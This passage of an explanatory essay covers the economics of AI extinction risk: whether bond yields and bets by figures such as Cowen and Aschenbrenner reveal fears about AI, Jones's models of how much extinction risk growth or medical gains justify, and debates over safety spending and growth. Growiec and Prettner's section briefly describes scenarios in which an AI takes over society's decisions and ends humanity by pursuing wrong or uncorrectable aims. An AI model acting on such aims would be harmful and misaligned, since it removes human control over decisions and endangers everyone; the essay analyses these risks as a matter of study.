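Many people who fear AI have invested based on their views, but they have bet on stocks rising. Yglesias wrote in September 2026 that their investment advice to him was mostly bullish. They told him to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, or to get a job at Anthropic and be paid partly in shares. Some recommended out-of-the-money calls on index funds, which are the reverse of Cowen's puts and pay only if the market rises a lot.

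He thinks this makes sense because, for most investors, the power worriers expect AI to have matters more than the chance of extinction. In financial terms, the opposite of fearing AI is thinking "it's all a bubble". Yglesias does find it a little embarrassing for the worriers that their view isn't easier to distinguish from optimism.

Cowen had already said that long positions don't count. Someone can be completely wrong about AI and still earn a normal return on shares, so owning them proves little. He thinks shorts are what "reveal your true soul". He is right about ordinary shares, but the calls Yglesias describes expire worthless if no boom comes, just as Cowen's puts do if no crash comes. People who buy those calls are risking money on their beliefs, but only on the belief that AI will be powerful, which the optimists share.

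Puts don't separate the camps very well either. A put on an AI company pays off if an AI bubble bursts, so it suits someone who thinks AI is overrated at least as well as someone who thinks it will kill people.

An investor can lose heavily on a bet about AI while AI keeps improving, as happened in July 2026. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had called for a crash programme on alignment in 2023, left OpenAI in 2024 and started a hedge fund called Situational Awareness. It bought shares in companies that supply chips, memory and data centres, and bet against software companies such as Adobe. Faber (2026) reported for CNBC, in *Star AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner is unwinding trades after steep losses*, that both sides of the bet had lost money. Shares in four companies that had been among the fund's largest holdings in the spring each fell by more than 35% that month, and the fund had to raise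 cash for its lenders.

The fund Situational Awareness lost 65% after fees in the third quarter, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026). In his column for The Free Press, Cowen put the loss at $35 billion, which is hard to reconcile with CNBC's description of a $24 billion fund. He did not find the loss especially worrying, because he thought the models and the knowledge behind them would survive even if some AI companies went bankrupt.

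The fund's trouble came from borrowing, which can force an investor to sell before a long-term forecast has had time to come true. Cowen's proposal avoids that danger because a buyer of puts can lose no more than their purchase price.

### What interest rates would show

Share prices are a poor guide to fears about AI, because a boom would probably raise them while extinction would make them worthless. In early 2023, the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish suggested a better measure, long-term real interest rates (interest rates after inflation), which should rise if investors expect either outcome. They made this argument in a forum post and later expanded it into a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023).

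People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. When fewer people want to save, borrowers have to offer more. With a separate term for extinction, the discounting formula from *Stubborn Attachments* becomes

*r* = *δ* + *γg* + *h*,

where *r* is now the real interest rate and *h* is the chance of extinction each year.

If impatience, *δ*, is 1% and *γ* is 1, the real rate is 3% when people expect ordinary growth of 2% and no danger of extinction. If they expect 10% growth, it rises to 11%. If they instead expect 2% growth and a 1% chance of extinction each year, it rises to only 4%, even though that risk adds up to 26% over 30 years. The paper's benchmark for transformative AI is growth of 30% a year, which would bring the real rate to 31%.

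Actual rates were far lower. The American 30-year real rate ended 2022 at 1.6%, and in 2021 Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at −2.4%. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years, or investors were badly wrong. Anyone who believed investors were wrong could make money by betting that real rates would rise.

Their evidence on growth is fairly good. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real interest rates came before faster growth over the next ten years. In forecasts from 89 countries, higher expected growth also went with higher rates. But inflation-linked bonds have existed for only a few decades, the ten-year periods overlap, and nobody has seen how rates behave when people expect growth of 30%.

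Growth would also have to make extra money less valuable, and AI might not do that. Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution, published this objection by Nicholas Decker in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025). Growth brings better goods, such as television, as well as more of the old ones. If a dollar will buy much better things in twenty years, people may want to save more, and real rates could fall. Chow and his co-authors had acknowledged this possibility in their paper.

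They had much less evidence on extinction and found almost no research linking it to interest rates, so they relied on studies of individuals. People in Malawi saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Both findings suggest that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, but neither shows that bond investors take the risk of human extinction into account.

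### Why rates have risen since 2022

Real rates have risen a good deal since the forum post. Halperin said in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) that the 30-year rate was 2.75% at the end of March 2026, its highest in at least 20 years. The ten-year rate, also 1.6% at the end of 2022, reached 2.91% on 2 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026).

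The bet that Chow and his colleagues described would therefore have made money. A 30-year inflation-linked bond that makes its whole payment at maturity loses about 29% of its value when its real yield rises from 1.6% to 2.75%. But the bet could have made money for reasons unrelated to their theory.

Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, looked for the cause of the rise of about one point since 2020 in the long-run real interest rate that investors expect. They estimated this rate and added up its movements in the three-day windows around major AI releases. If excitement about AI had driven the increase, much of it should have happened in those windows, but the rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points in them. News about government deficits explained about a fifth of the increase, and the rest remained unexplained.

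The method could miss a gradual change of opinion between releases, and the estimates stop at the end of 2025, before the latest rise. Halperin mentioned that AI could also raise rates through the huge sums technology companies are borrowing to build data centres. That borrowing would push rates up even if investors expected only ordinary growth.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) had already reported that yields fall around AI releases. The latest version, from July 2026, covers 30 releases by four leading companies. Long-term yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that led forecasters to expect general AI sooner.

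The simple theory predicts the opposite if good news about AI makes investors expect faster growth. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) covered an earlier version of the paper and answered the question in its title with "No". Andrews and Farboodi now lean toward the view that investors do take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, because AI releases move the prices of bonds that have no direct connection with AI.

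Falling yields may even support Cowen's own forecast. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, the economists Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron argue that yields can fall without investors expecting less growth. If AI improves the government's finances, its bonds become safer, and investors will accept less interest on them. Cowen expects AI to help bring the national debt under control, so by their argument good news about AI should lower Treasury yields. But Björkegren found in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) that yields rise after the release of models that anyone can download.

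Because so many things affect interest rates, they can only rule out extreme expectations. Halperin thinks investors clearly don't expect 30% growth in the next decade or two with any confidence, and that expecting even 10% would push rates up a lot. But he said it would be hard to detect an expectation of 5% growth, which would still be astounding by recent standards. Prices therefore give some support to Cowen's view that AI will change the economy slowly, but they can't show whether it will add half a percentage point to growth or two points.

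### Why extinction leaves little trace in prices

Suppose investors expect growth of 2% a year over the next decade, but give a 10% chance to 30% a year instead. With *γ* at 1, the ten-year real rate rises by only about one point, because money would be worth much less to people in a boom, and investors therefore value a bond mainly for what it would pay if the boom didn't come. A 10% chance of extinction instead of a boom would also raise the rate by about one point, so nobody could tell from the rate which of the two investors had in mind. The rise is also no larger than the one that Christensen and Rudebusch could not explain.

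Andrews and Farboodi ran into the same problem. If changes in the yearly chance of an "extreme outcome" moved yields, their simplest model implies that the average release lowered that chance by about 0.1 points. But their extreme outcomes include both extinction and a world so rich that nobody needs money.

Comparing the prices of different investments doesn't show how likely investors think extinction is. A bond and a share that pay out on the same date are both worthless if nobody is alive on that date. As Andrews and Farboodi show, the chance of extinction lowers both prices in the same proportion, so it doesn't change the ratio between them. Likewise, comparing the price of Cowen's puts with that of a bond can show how likely investors think a crash is if people survive, but not how likely they think a sudden end is.

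Unlike fear of extinction, fear of a catastrophe with survivors pushes real interest rates down, because people who fear being poor save more. If investors feared both, the two effects could partly cancel out, and rates might look normal.

Investors also have little to gain from correcting a price that ignores the risk of extinction. Someone who borrows $100,000 for ten years at a real rate of 2.9% will owe about $133,000. If they see a 10% chance of extinction before the loan is due, they expect to repay about $120,000, which makes the loan about one percentage point a year cheaper. Most households borrow at more than a point above the government's rate, so even a fear that large wouldn't make the loan a bargain. Big investors can borrow more cheaply, but they gain only if they spend the money, or other investors come to share their fear, before extinction.

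## How much extinction risk extra growth would justify

Economists can ask how much extinction risk people should accept, even though market prices cannot show how much they expect. In the spring of 2023, Cowen was asking for a formal model of how AI might destroy humanity. That November, in *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) modelled how large a chance of extinction is worth taking if AI would otherwise make people much richer. That question bears more directly on Cowen's case for going ahead.

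Jones's models are useful because they show which assumptions change the answer to whether AI should be stopped, and by how much. He does not answer that question himself, and he calls his figures for the danger "completely made up".

### What a year of life is worth

Jones first puts growth and survival in the same units. American government agencies value an average life at about $10 million when they decide how much to spend on road and bridge safety. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that comes to $250,000 a year. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years' consumption.

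He then needs a formula for how wellbeing, or *utility*, rises with consumption. He uses a standard one with a constant added:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ).

Here c is consumption as a multiple of today's American average, and γ (gamma) is the same as in the discounting formula. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2 and an eighth as much if γ is 3. At γ = 1 the formula becomes ū + log c, which economists call log utility.

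The constant ū stands for the value of being alive. Jones gives death a utility of zero. If γ is above 1, the rest of the formula is negative, so without the constant even a very rich life would rank below death. He sets ū so that a year of life today is worth six years' consumption, which gives:

- γ = 1: u(c) = 6 + log c
- γ = 2: u(c) = 7 − 1/c
- γ = 3: u(c) = 6.5 − 1/(2c²)

All three formulas give today's average American a utility of 6, but they differ on how much better life can get.

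### A single gamble

The effect of γ is easiest to see in a simplified version of the problem, which is not one of Jones's own models. Suppose a society can take one gamble. With probability d everyone dies at once, and otherwise everyone becomes rich at once and stays rich. If the society wants the highest expected utility, it should accept when

(1 − d) × u(rich) ≥ u(now).

The benefit considered here is the extra income from 40 years of growth at 10% a year instead of 2%. With continuous compounding, which Jones uses, people end up e^(0.08 × 40), or about 24.5, times as rich as they would be with 2% growth.

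| γ | Utility now | Utility when 24.5 times as rich | Highest acceptable risk | Highest acceptable risk for unlimited wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 9.20 | 35% | anything short of certain death |
| 2 | 6 | 6.96 | 14% | 14% |
| 3 | 6 | 6.50 | just under 7.7% | 7.7% |

With log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to utility, so utility has no ceiling. When γ is above 1, it does. At γ = 2 the ceiling is 7, and each doubling of consumption closes half of the remaining gap. Today's average American is already at 6, so even unlimited wealth could make life only a sixth better. Gaining that 1 would justify at most a one-in-seven risk of extinction, which would mean losing the 6. At γ = 3 the ceiling is 6.5, which leaves even less to gain.

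This version makes the gamble look too good, because it compares a rich future with today. Without AI, 40 years of growth at 2% would still make people 2.2 times as rich, compared with about 55 times as rich with AI. If the society compares those two futures instead, the acceptable risk falls, because ordinary growth would have supplied the most valuable part of the gain anyway. It falls only slightly with log utility, to 32%, but drops to 6% at γ = 2 and to less than 2% at γ = 3.

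### How long to run a dangerous AI

In Jones's first model, a society can switch on an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but brings a constant yearly chance of extinction, δ. The society chooses how many years to run it. For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger arrive immediately and that consumption then stays level forever.

Each extra year of running the AI adds g, the growth rate, to consumption and costs a chance δ of losing everything. The society should therefore stop when

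value of a year of life = g / δ,

with the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. This value starts at six and rises as people get richer, because they have more to live for and less need of extra money. The size of the population and the discount rate drop out, since they scale the gain and the loss equally.

If the extinction risk is 1% a year, g/δ is 10, so the society should run the AI until a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. With log utility that takes 40 years, over which consumption rises 55-fold and the total chance of extinction is 33%. At γ = 2 the society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk. At γ = 3 it should stop after less than two and a half years, with a total risk of 2%.

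If the danger is 2% a year, g/δ is only 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the society should never switch the AI on, even with log utility. Doubling the yearly risk from 1% to 2% changes the best policy from forty years of rapid growth to none. Nobody can measure the danger from AI well enough to tell 1% a year from 2%, so a government could not safely base its policy on this model.

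The rule also implies that poorer people should accept more risk than richer people. At γ = 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at only two and a half years of their own consumption, so they should want to switch on even the more dangerous AI. Most people in the world consume much less than that, so a decision that suits the average American may not suit them.

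In *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, Tom Houlden changed this model so that the economy grew at 2% a year whenever the AI was off. With γ very close to 1 and a risk of 1% a year, the best length of time to run the AI fell from 37 years to 15, and the total risk fell from about 31% to 14%.

### Go ahead or never

Jones's second model is closer to the choice Cowen describes. A society either adopts AI permanently or never adopts it, and adoption carries a one-time risk of extinction at the start. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which implies a life expectancy of 100 years. Jones also discounts the future at 1% a year, after allowing for births. The table shows the highest risk this society should accept.

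| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption at once | Unlimited consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

The third column covers the most extreme hope for AI, a singularity that makes everyone infinitely rich. At γ = 2, this prospect raises the acceptable risk only from 4.9% to 7.1%, again because utility has a ceiling. With exact log utility, the society should accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this conclusion unappealing, and it is a good reason to doubt that log utility describes what people want.

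In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2025) said he would never take a one-in-three chance of killing everyone for 10% growth, and concluded, "I'm not log utility at all".

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) treat a γ of 1.5 as realistic, based on studies of people's ordinary economic choices. At that value, 10% growth would justify an extinction risk of about 10% in Jones's second model. But those studies cover people whose incomes differ by modest amounts, and nobody has observed a society fifty times as rich as America. The ceiling on utility, on which much of the case for caution depends, is therefore an extrapolation. If AI brings wholly new kinds of goods, as Nicholas Decker suggested in the debate over interest rates, utility might keep rising for longer than the formula predicts.

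The people who decide may also have a different γ from everyone else. In slides for another 2025 talk, Jones wondered whether entrepreneurs were not very risk-averse. Growiec and Prettner worry that a few unusually risk-tolerant political leaders and company heads will make the choice for everyone. The head of an AI company who has log utility could sincerely believe that a 20% risk was worth taking, while most of the people exposed to it would refuse.

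### Why cures matter more than consumption

The largest differences in Jones's table come from longer lives. At γ = 3, the acceptable risk is 1.9% if AI only raises growth to 10%, and 26.5% if it also halves the death rate. Jones told his San Francisco audience, "I don't care what kills me, I care about not dying". Longer lives make such a difference because extra consumption loses most of its value as people get richer, while an extra year of life does not.

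If each year of life is equally good, the future's present value is one year's utility divided by the sum of the discount rate and the death rate. Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% lowers that sum from 2% to 1.5%, which makes the future worth a third more. A society should give up as much as 25% of its chance of survival for that gain, since at that point the lower chance of survival exactly offsets the more valuable future. Faster growth adds only a few percentage points to the 25%.

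Cowen hopes that AI-assisted bioscience will bring cures, but he expects them to take about forty years, while Jones's model assumes that the death rate halves at once. If it halves only after forty years, the acceptable risk in the same calculation falls from 25% to about 13%. Jones has since argued that bottlenecks will slow AI's benefits but may speed up its dangers, which would lower the figure further.

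Jones also treats a 10% chance of human extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Each person faces the same chance of dying in both cases, but extinction would also end every family, language and project that survivors would have continued. He accepts that many people see the two as different and that this would make them more cautious. If extinction were twice as bad as the same number of separate deaths, the 25% would fall to about 14%.

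Even after these adjustments, the acceptable risk is far larger than extra consumption could justify at γ = 2 or 3. For people who care mainly about those now alive, medicine is by far the best reason to accept risk from AI.

### Whether future people count

Giving more weight to the future raises the acceptable risk if AI saves lives and lowers it if AI doesn't. If AI brings unlimited consumption but no medical progress, the acceptable risk at γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1% when Jones lowers his discount rate from 1% to −0.45%. (The rate can be negative because it allows for births, which add people to the future.) As the total discount rate, including deaths, approaches zero, the acceptable risk does too, because extinction would end an endless future and wealth can at most make each year of it slightly better.

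If AI also halves the death rate, the extinction risk that a society maximising expected value should accept rises to about ten in eleven, or 91%. The death rate is part of the total discount rate, which is 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with it, so the future with AI is worth about eleven times as much.

This result is surprising for a model that gives weight to the distant future. It partly reflects the assumption that the birth rate stays the same, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. Jones tries a version without permanent population growth, in which the same number of people are born each year but live twice as long, so twice as many people are alive at any time. If the future is not discounted, the acceptable risk is still 50%.

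Both versions assume that people who turn down AI will never find the same cures. That is hard to believe, because life expectancy rose for more than a century without AI. If they would instead double life expectancy a hundred years later, the acceptable risk in Jones's second version falls from 50% to about 6%, assuming civilisation lasts for Cowen's half-joking horizon of 800 years. It falls to about 0.5% if civilisation lasts for the 9,500 years implied by Cowen's more considered estimate.

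As in Bostrom's comparison, extinction would destroy far more of a long future than delay would. But a person who is sixty today gains nothing from a cure that arrives in a hundred years. Faster medical progress therefore justifies a large risk of extinction if only people alive today count, but a small one if future people count equally and would get the cures anyway.

### How much to spend on making AI safer

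People can go ahead with AI and still reduce some of the danger. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that people will build advanced AI and asks how much they should spend to make it safer.

He starts from Covid-19, which killed about 0.3% of the people it threatened. Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's GDP to limit the deaths. The median AI researcher in a large survey put the existential risk from AI at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. If a life is valued at $10 million, people should be willing to pay $100,000 each, more than a year's GDP per person, to remove even a 1% risk of death.

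The amount worth spending also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In Jones's main case, the risk is 1% over the next decade, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk, leaving 0.75%. Counting only people now alive, Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years.

When he changes one assumption at a time, the answer ranges from 5.9% to 23.2% of GDP. It rises to 29.5% when he gives some weight to a future population the same size as the present one. He ran ten million simulations with randomly chosen inputs, and the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. In 65% of the simulations, the best policy was to spend at least 1%. In 33%, it was to spend nothing, because the danger was very small or money did little to reduce it.

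These figures look too high for the model's own inputs. With GDP per person at $85,000, spending 15.8% of it a year for ten years comes to about $134,000 per person. That is more than the $100,000 people would pay to remove the whole risk, yet it lowers the risk only from 1% to 0.67%. This is probably because the March 2025 draft counts income in ten-year blocks but values a life using annual consumption. The simulations use the same method, so their average is probably too high as well.

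In the main case, where the initial risk is 1%, spending a year's GDP costs $85,000 a person and cuts the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth only $25,000. If the initial risk is 5%, the same spending cuts it by 1.25 points, which is worth $125,000. On these assumptions about how much spending reduces the risk, spending that much makes sense only for people who think the danger is well above 1%.

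Jones's more modest proposal is easier to defend. He told the San Francisco audience that spending $100 billion a year would be easy to justify, and guessed that companies and others now spend perhaps $1 billion. Over ten years, $100 billion a year would cost each American about $3,000, which is worth paying if it lowers the risk by 0.03 percentage points, say from 1% to 0.97%. Because current spending is so low, there are probably still some cheap ways to reduce the danger, though Jones said he did not know whether the field could use $100 billion well.

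Jones's reasoning does not depend on counting trillions of future people. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more government spending to prevent catastrophes. Cowen could accept this kind of argument, since he has funded alignment research himself. He would be less happy with Jones's proposal to raise the money through a very heavy tax on AI chips, which is meant partly to slow development.

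### A much more cautious planner

Growiec and Prettner, economists in Warsaw and Vienna, ask Jones's question with a more detailed account of how things could go wrong. (The "p(doom)" in their title is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) They divide the danger into four steps: transformative AI arrives, it takes over the main decisions in society, its aims are wrong from the start, or its aims are right at first but it cannot correct them later. If the probabilities of these steps are p₁ to p₄, then

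p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

Setting all four probabilities to 50% gives a total of about 19%. Growiec and Prettner call this case "radically agnostic", but Cowen used almost the same words for refusing to give any probabilities. Growiec and Prettner's version requires a precise number for each step, and the total would be different if they had divided the problem into more steps.

They describe several ways an AI in control could end humanity. It might not care about people. It might pursue a measure of human welfare that leaves out something essential, such as breathable air, or includes something deadly, such as an addictive new drug. It might let the side effects of rapid growth build up until they became fatal, or it might stop working after people had forgotten how to live without it.

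Growiec and Prettner then ask how much extinction risk a planner who cared about human welfare would accept. In their main case, growth rises from 1.75% to 30% a year, the discount rate is 3% and γ is 1.5. The planner would accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. If extinction were certain to come eventually, the planner would build AI only if extinction were at least 196 years away. If the yearly extinction risk rose steadily with the logarithm of consumption, the planner would never build it.

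Changing γ has an even bigger effect here than in Jones's models. With log utility (γ = 1), the planner would accept an immediate extinction risk of 45%, but at γ = 2 the limit is about 0.001%, or one in 90,000. Greater patience raises the acceptable risk with log utility and lowers it at γ = 1.5. When the discount rate falls from 5% to 0.2%, the limit rises from 34% to 88% in the first case and falls from 0.28% to 0.08% in the second. This happens because log utility has no ceiling, so a patient planner gives more weight to the gains from an ever richer future. At γ = 1.5 utility has a ceiling, which limits those gains, so the patient planner mostly considers the good future that extinction would destroy.

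The 0.28% figure is so much lower than Jones's results mainly because the two models place different values on being alive. Growiec and Prettner assign zero utility to consuming the bare minimum needed to survive, rather than basing the value of life on evidence about what people pay for safety. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. Average American consumption is roughly $47,000 a year, so the model in effect assumes that a person could live on a dollar a year.

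With γ at 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years' consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. With γ at 2, the figure is about 47,000. Using Jones's value and keeping everything else in their main case the same raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%. Jones's value is far more plausible, because people regularly accept small risks of death for higher pay. The finding that society should tolerate almost no risk therefore comes mostly from the choice of units.

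Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much the planner would pay to remove the danger. They use log utility because with a higher γ the planner would either refuse to build AI or give up nearly everything to make it safe. The planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction, and 92% to avoid certain extinction in a hundred years.

Those shares follow from growth of 30% a year, though they sound absurd. At that rate consumption grows eightfold in about seven years, so a planner who gives up seven eighths of it in effect delays the boom by seven years. Few people would refuse that delay if it avoided a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies.

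Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. They are probably right, but these percentages do not prove it, because the planner is paying for guaranteed safety, which nobody can provide. Unlike Jones, Growiec and Prettner do not model how much safety a given amount of money buys.

### What the models do to Cowen's argument

Jones's second model can account for what people would lose by going without AI, using Cowen's forecast that growth will rise from 2% to 2.5% a year. If faster growth were AI's only benefit, the highest acceptable extinction risk would be about 3% with near-log utility, 0.8% at γ = 2 and 0.4% at γ = 3. Unless γ is close to 1, the extra growth would not justify even the 1% risk that the safety record of past inventions suggests.

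Cowen could object that growth would not stay at 2% without AI. If it fell to 1%, the acceptable risk at γ = 2 would rise from 0.8% to about 3.4%. This would strengthen his case, but 3.4% is still well below Ord's one in ten.

Cowen could also say that an AI that adds only half a percentage point to growth is not powerful enough to kill everyone. Jones notes that the worlds in which AI brings the greatest gains are probably also the most dangerous. Growiec and Prettner build this into their model, where growth can explode only if AI takes over decisions from slower humans. In their terms, Cowen expects a future without this takeover, which carries no extinction risk from AI. But he would then be relying on a forecast that AI will stay fairly weak, and his agnosticism gives him no special reason to trust that forecast.

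Better medicine supports Cowen's case much more than faster growth does. If AI raised growth to only 2.5% but halved the death rate immediately, the acceptable extinction risk would be about 26% at both γ = 2 and γ = 3. So Cowen is right that growth figures leave out much of what AI could do, and his case would be stronger if he talked less about the national debt and more about disease.

Jones's rule may still allow more risk than Cowen would accept. Cowen guessed in 2018 that human life could become twice as good. In the simple gamble, a society that could double its utility should accept any extinction risk below 50%. Cowen refused almost the same double-or-nothing bet in 2019. He has never said how much extra weight he gives to extinction, so nobody can calculate the risk he would accept.

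The models also allow growth only to increase the danger or leave it unchanged, but in work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, faster growth can make a society safer. If AI lowered other risks enough, Cowen's case for it would not depend on extra consumption outweighing the danger.

Future people pose the hardest problem for Cowen's position. The medical case for accepting a large risk of extinction is strongest for someone who cares mainly about people alive today, many of whom will die if cures come late. Cowen refuses to discount the lives of people in the distant future, so his best argument for taking the risk is much weaker if those people would eventually get the same cures without AI.

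## Whether slower progress makes the world safer

Jones compares AI with a future that carries no risk of extinction, but Cowen thinks no such future is possible. If he is right, growth can reduce the risk of extinction as well as raise incomes.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at Columbia University, built a formal model of the idea in *Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner 2019), before Cowen wrote his 2023 essay. Cowen posted the abstract that September in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk and growth* (2019). Aschenbrenner later rewrote the paper with Philip Trammell, an Oxford economist, and they thanked Cowen for his comments. The model takes the danger as given and shows how growth changes it, so it doesn't meet Cowen's demand for a model of how AI would cause a catastrophe.

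### State risk and transition risk

*State risk* is danger that builds up the longer the world stays in a given condition, such as one with large nuclear arsenals. *Transition risk* is danger from moving to a new condition, such as switching on an AI that nobody may be able to control. The forum post *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* credits the distinction to Bostrom, who used the term "step risk", and the name "transition risk" to Ord.

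If the yearly hazard is *h*, the chance of surviving *t* years is

e^(−*ht*).

The chance of avoiding a catastrophe shrinks towards zero over time if *h* stays constant, however small it is, as in MacAskill's 0.1% example. A civilisation has a chance of lasting indefinitely only if the hazard keeps falling fast enough for the yearly risks to add up to a finite total. If the hazard starts at 0.1% a year and halves every century, the total is about 0.14, which leaves an 87% chance of never having a catastrophe.

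In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) illustrate the problem with stagnation by imagining a shock that returns the world to 1924. Life might be safer at first, but people would have to go through the nuclear standoffs again. A world that kept repeating the century would presumably destroy itself eventually.

Speed matters because it determines how long the world spends at each dangerous stage. Suppose the hazard depends only on the level of technology, *A*. Then

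total hazard = ∫ (yearly hazard at *A* ÷ speed of passing through *A*) d*A*.

Doubling the speed of progress halves the years of exposure to risk. If the world needs 200 years to reach safety and faces a 0.2% risk of catastrophe each year, the total chance of catastrophe is 33%. If it makes the same progress in 100 years at the same annual risk, the chance is 18%. The faster route is therefore the better choice even if it adds a one-off transition risk of up to about 18%, since surviving two 18% risks in a row is about as likely as surviving one of 33%.

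The example assumes that the world eventually becomes safe. If the hazard stays at 0.2% a year forever, catastrophe eventually comes whether progress is fast or slow. This is a problem for Cowen, who expects war to end civilisation within centuries. Someone that pessimistic can still want growth for the good years it brings, but can't say it makes long-term survival more likely. Stagnation might even help civilisation last longer. A world that stopped at a hazard of 0.01% a year would last 10,000 years on average, far longer than Cowen expects ours to.

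### Why richer societies might buy more safety

Aschenbrenner argued in 2019 that the hazard could eventually fall because people care more about safety as they get richer, for the same reason that a year of life gains value in Jones's models. At γ = 2, a year of life is worth six years' consumption to today's average American, 13 to someone twice as rich and 69 to someone ten times as rich. So a rich society should move workers and scientists from making consumer goods to making life safer, even if it cares little about the distant future.

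*Existential risk and growth* (Aschenbrenner 2020) models a hazard of catastrophe that rises with total consumption and falls with total spending on safety. The outcome depends on the *scale effect*, the change in the hazard when both double. If the hazard falls, a society that always spends the same share of its income on safety will eventually be safe. If it rises moderately, the society has to spend a growing share, and the hazard climbs before it comes down. Economists call this hump a *Kuznets curve* and have proposed the same shape for pollution. If the hazard rises steeply and safety research runs into sharply diminishing returns, no amount of spending prevents an eventual catastrophe. The paper keeps the hump as its main result, which would mean that we live in Sagan's "time of perils", able to destroy ourselves but not yet rich enough to pay for much protection.

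In the version with Trammell, long-term survival is possible only if γ is above 1. When γ is 1 or less, people want more consumption so strongly that they never give up enough of it for safety. In Jones's models, a γ above 1 also makes extra income a poor reason to risk extinction. So the same preferences that should make people wary of risking extinction for AI's riches also give them more reason to value growth for the safety it could fund.

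Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulated a world with a γ of 1.5 and growth of 2% a year. They set today's hazard at 0.1% a year, a figure the economist Nicholas Stern used in his 2007 review of climate change. In their simulation, the hazard rises for about 25 more years and then slowly declines, which gives civilisation a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. Jumping ten years ahead would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. The other rows of the table apply the same simulation, approximately, to other kinds of faster progress, and the last column shows the one-off risk that would cancel the gain.

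| Faster progress | Chance of survival | One-off risk that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | none |
| A ten-year leap | 65.7% | 1.1% |
| Growth of 2.5% for 40 years, then 2% | 66% | 1.5% |
| Growth of 2.5% forever | 71% | 8% |
| A century of progress in a decade | 74% | 12% |

In Jones's model, the extra income from the half point of growth that Cowen forecasts justified a risk of 0.8% at γ = 2. If growth is valued for making the world safer, the same half point could justify a risk of 8%, but only if AI kept growth higher for centuries. A boost that lasted 40 years would justify 1.5%. Ord's one-in-ten risk would be worth taking only for something like the century of progress in a decade that MacAskill has discussed.

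### Would the money go to safety?

These results assume that governments spend the right amount on safety as their countries get richer. Carl Shulman, a researcher on catastrophic risks, objected in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* that rich countries still build dangerous weapons if they fear being conquered. This objection is a serious problem for anyone who, like Cowen, worries most about nuclear war. The United States became several times richer during the nuclear age and still keeps thousands of warheads.

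Thorstad raises another objection in *High risk, low reward*, which is that Aschenbrenner's first model tied the danger to consumption, while the most worrying risks seem to come from technology itself. A society could consume less and still know how to make a deadly virus. The later version of the model makes the hazard depend directly on technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this answers Thorstad. It partly answers him, though they still assume that giving up consumption can reduce the danger from any technology.

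Timing is also a problem. A reader in the 2019 discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* asked why the paper's graphs covered hundreds of years when debates about AI usually concern the next 20 to 100. If powerful AI arrives within a decade, ordinary growth will have made people only about a fifth richer by then, which is too little to change their attitude to safety much.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which faster technological growth is disastrous. Suppose protective measures improve over time at a rate that doesn't depend on how advanced technology is. If technology grows slowly, the measures keep up and civilisation has some chance of surviving, but if it grows faster, they fall behind and the chance drops to zero. Alignment could work like this if researchers need years to understand a system and more money or computing power can't shorten that time.

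The main result also concerns an acceleration of all technology together. It does not cover speeding up AI while vaccines and arms control continue at their old pace. Trammell and Aschenbrenner did not argue against regulation either, since growth makes the world in their model safer partly by bringing strict regulation sooner.

### When the danger comes from the step

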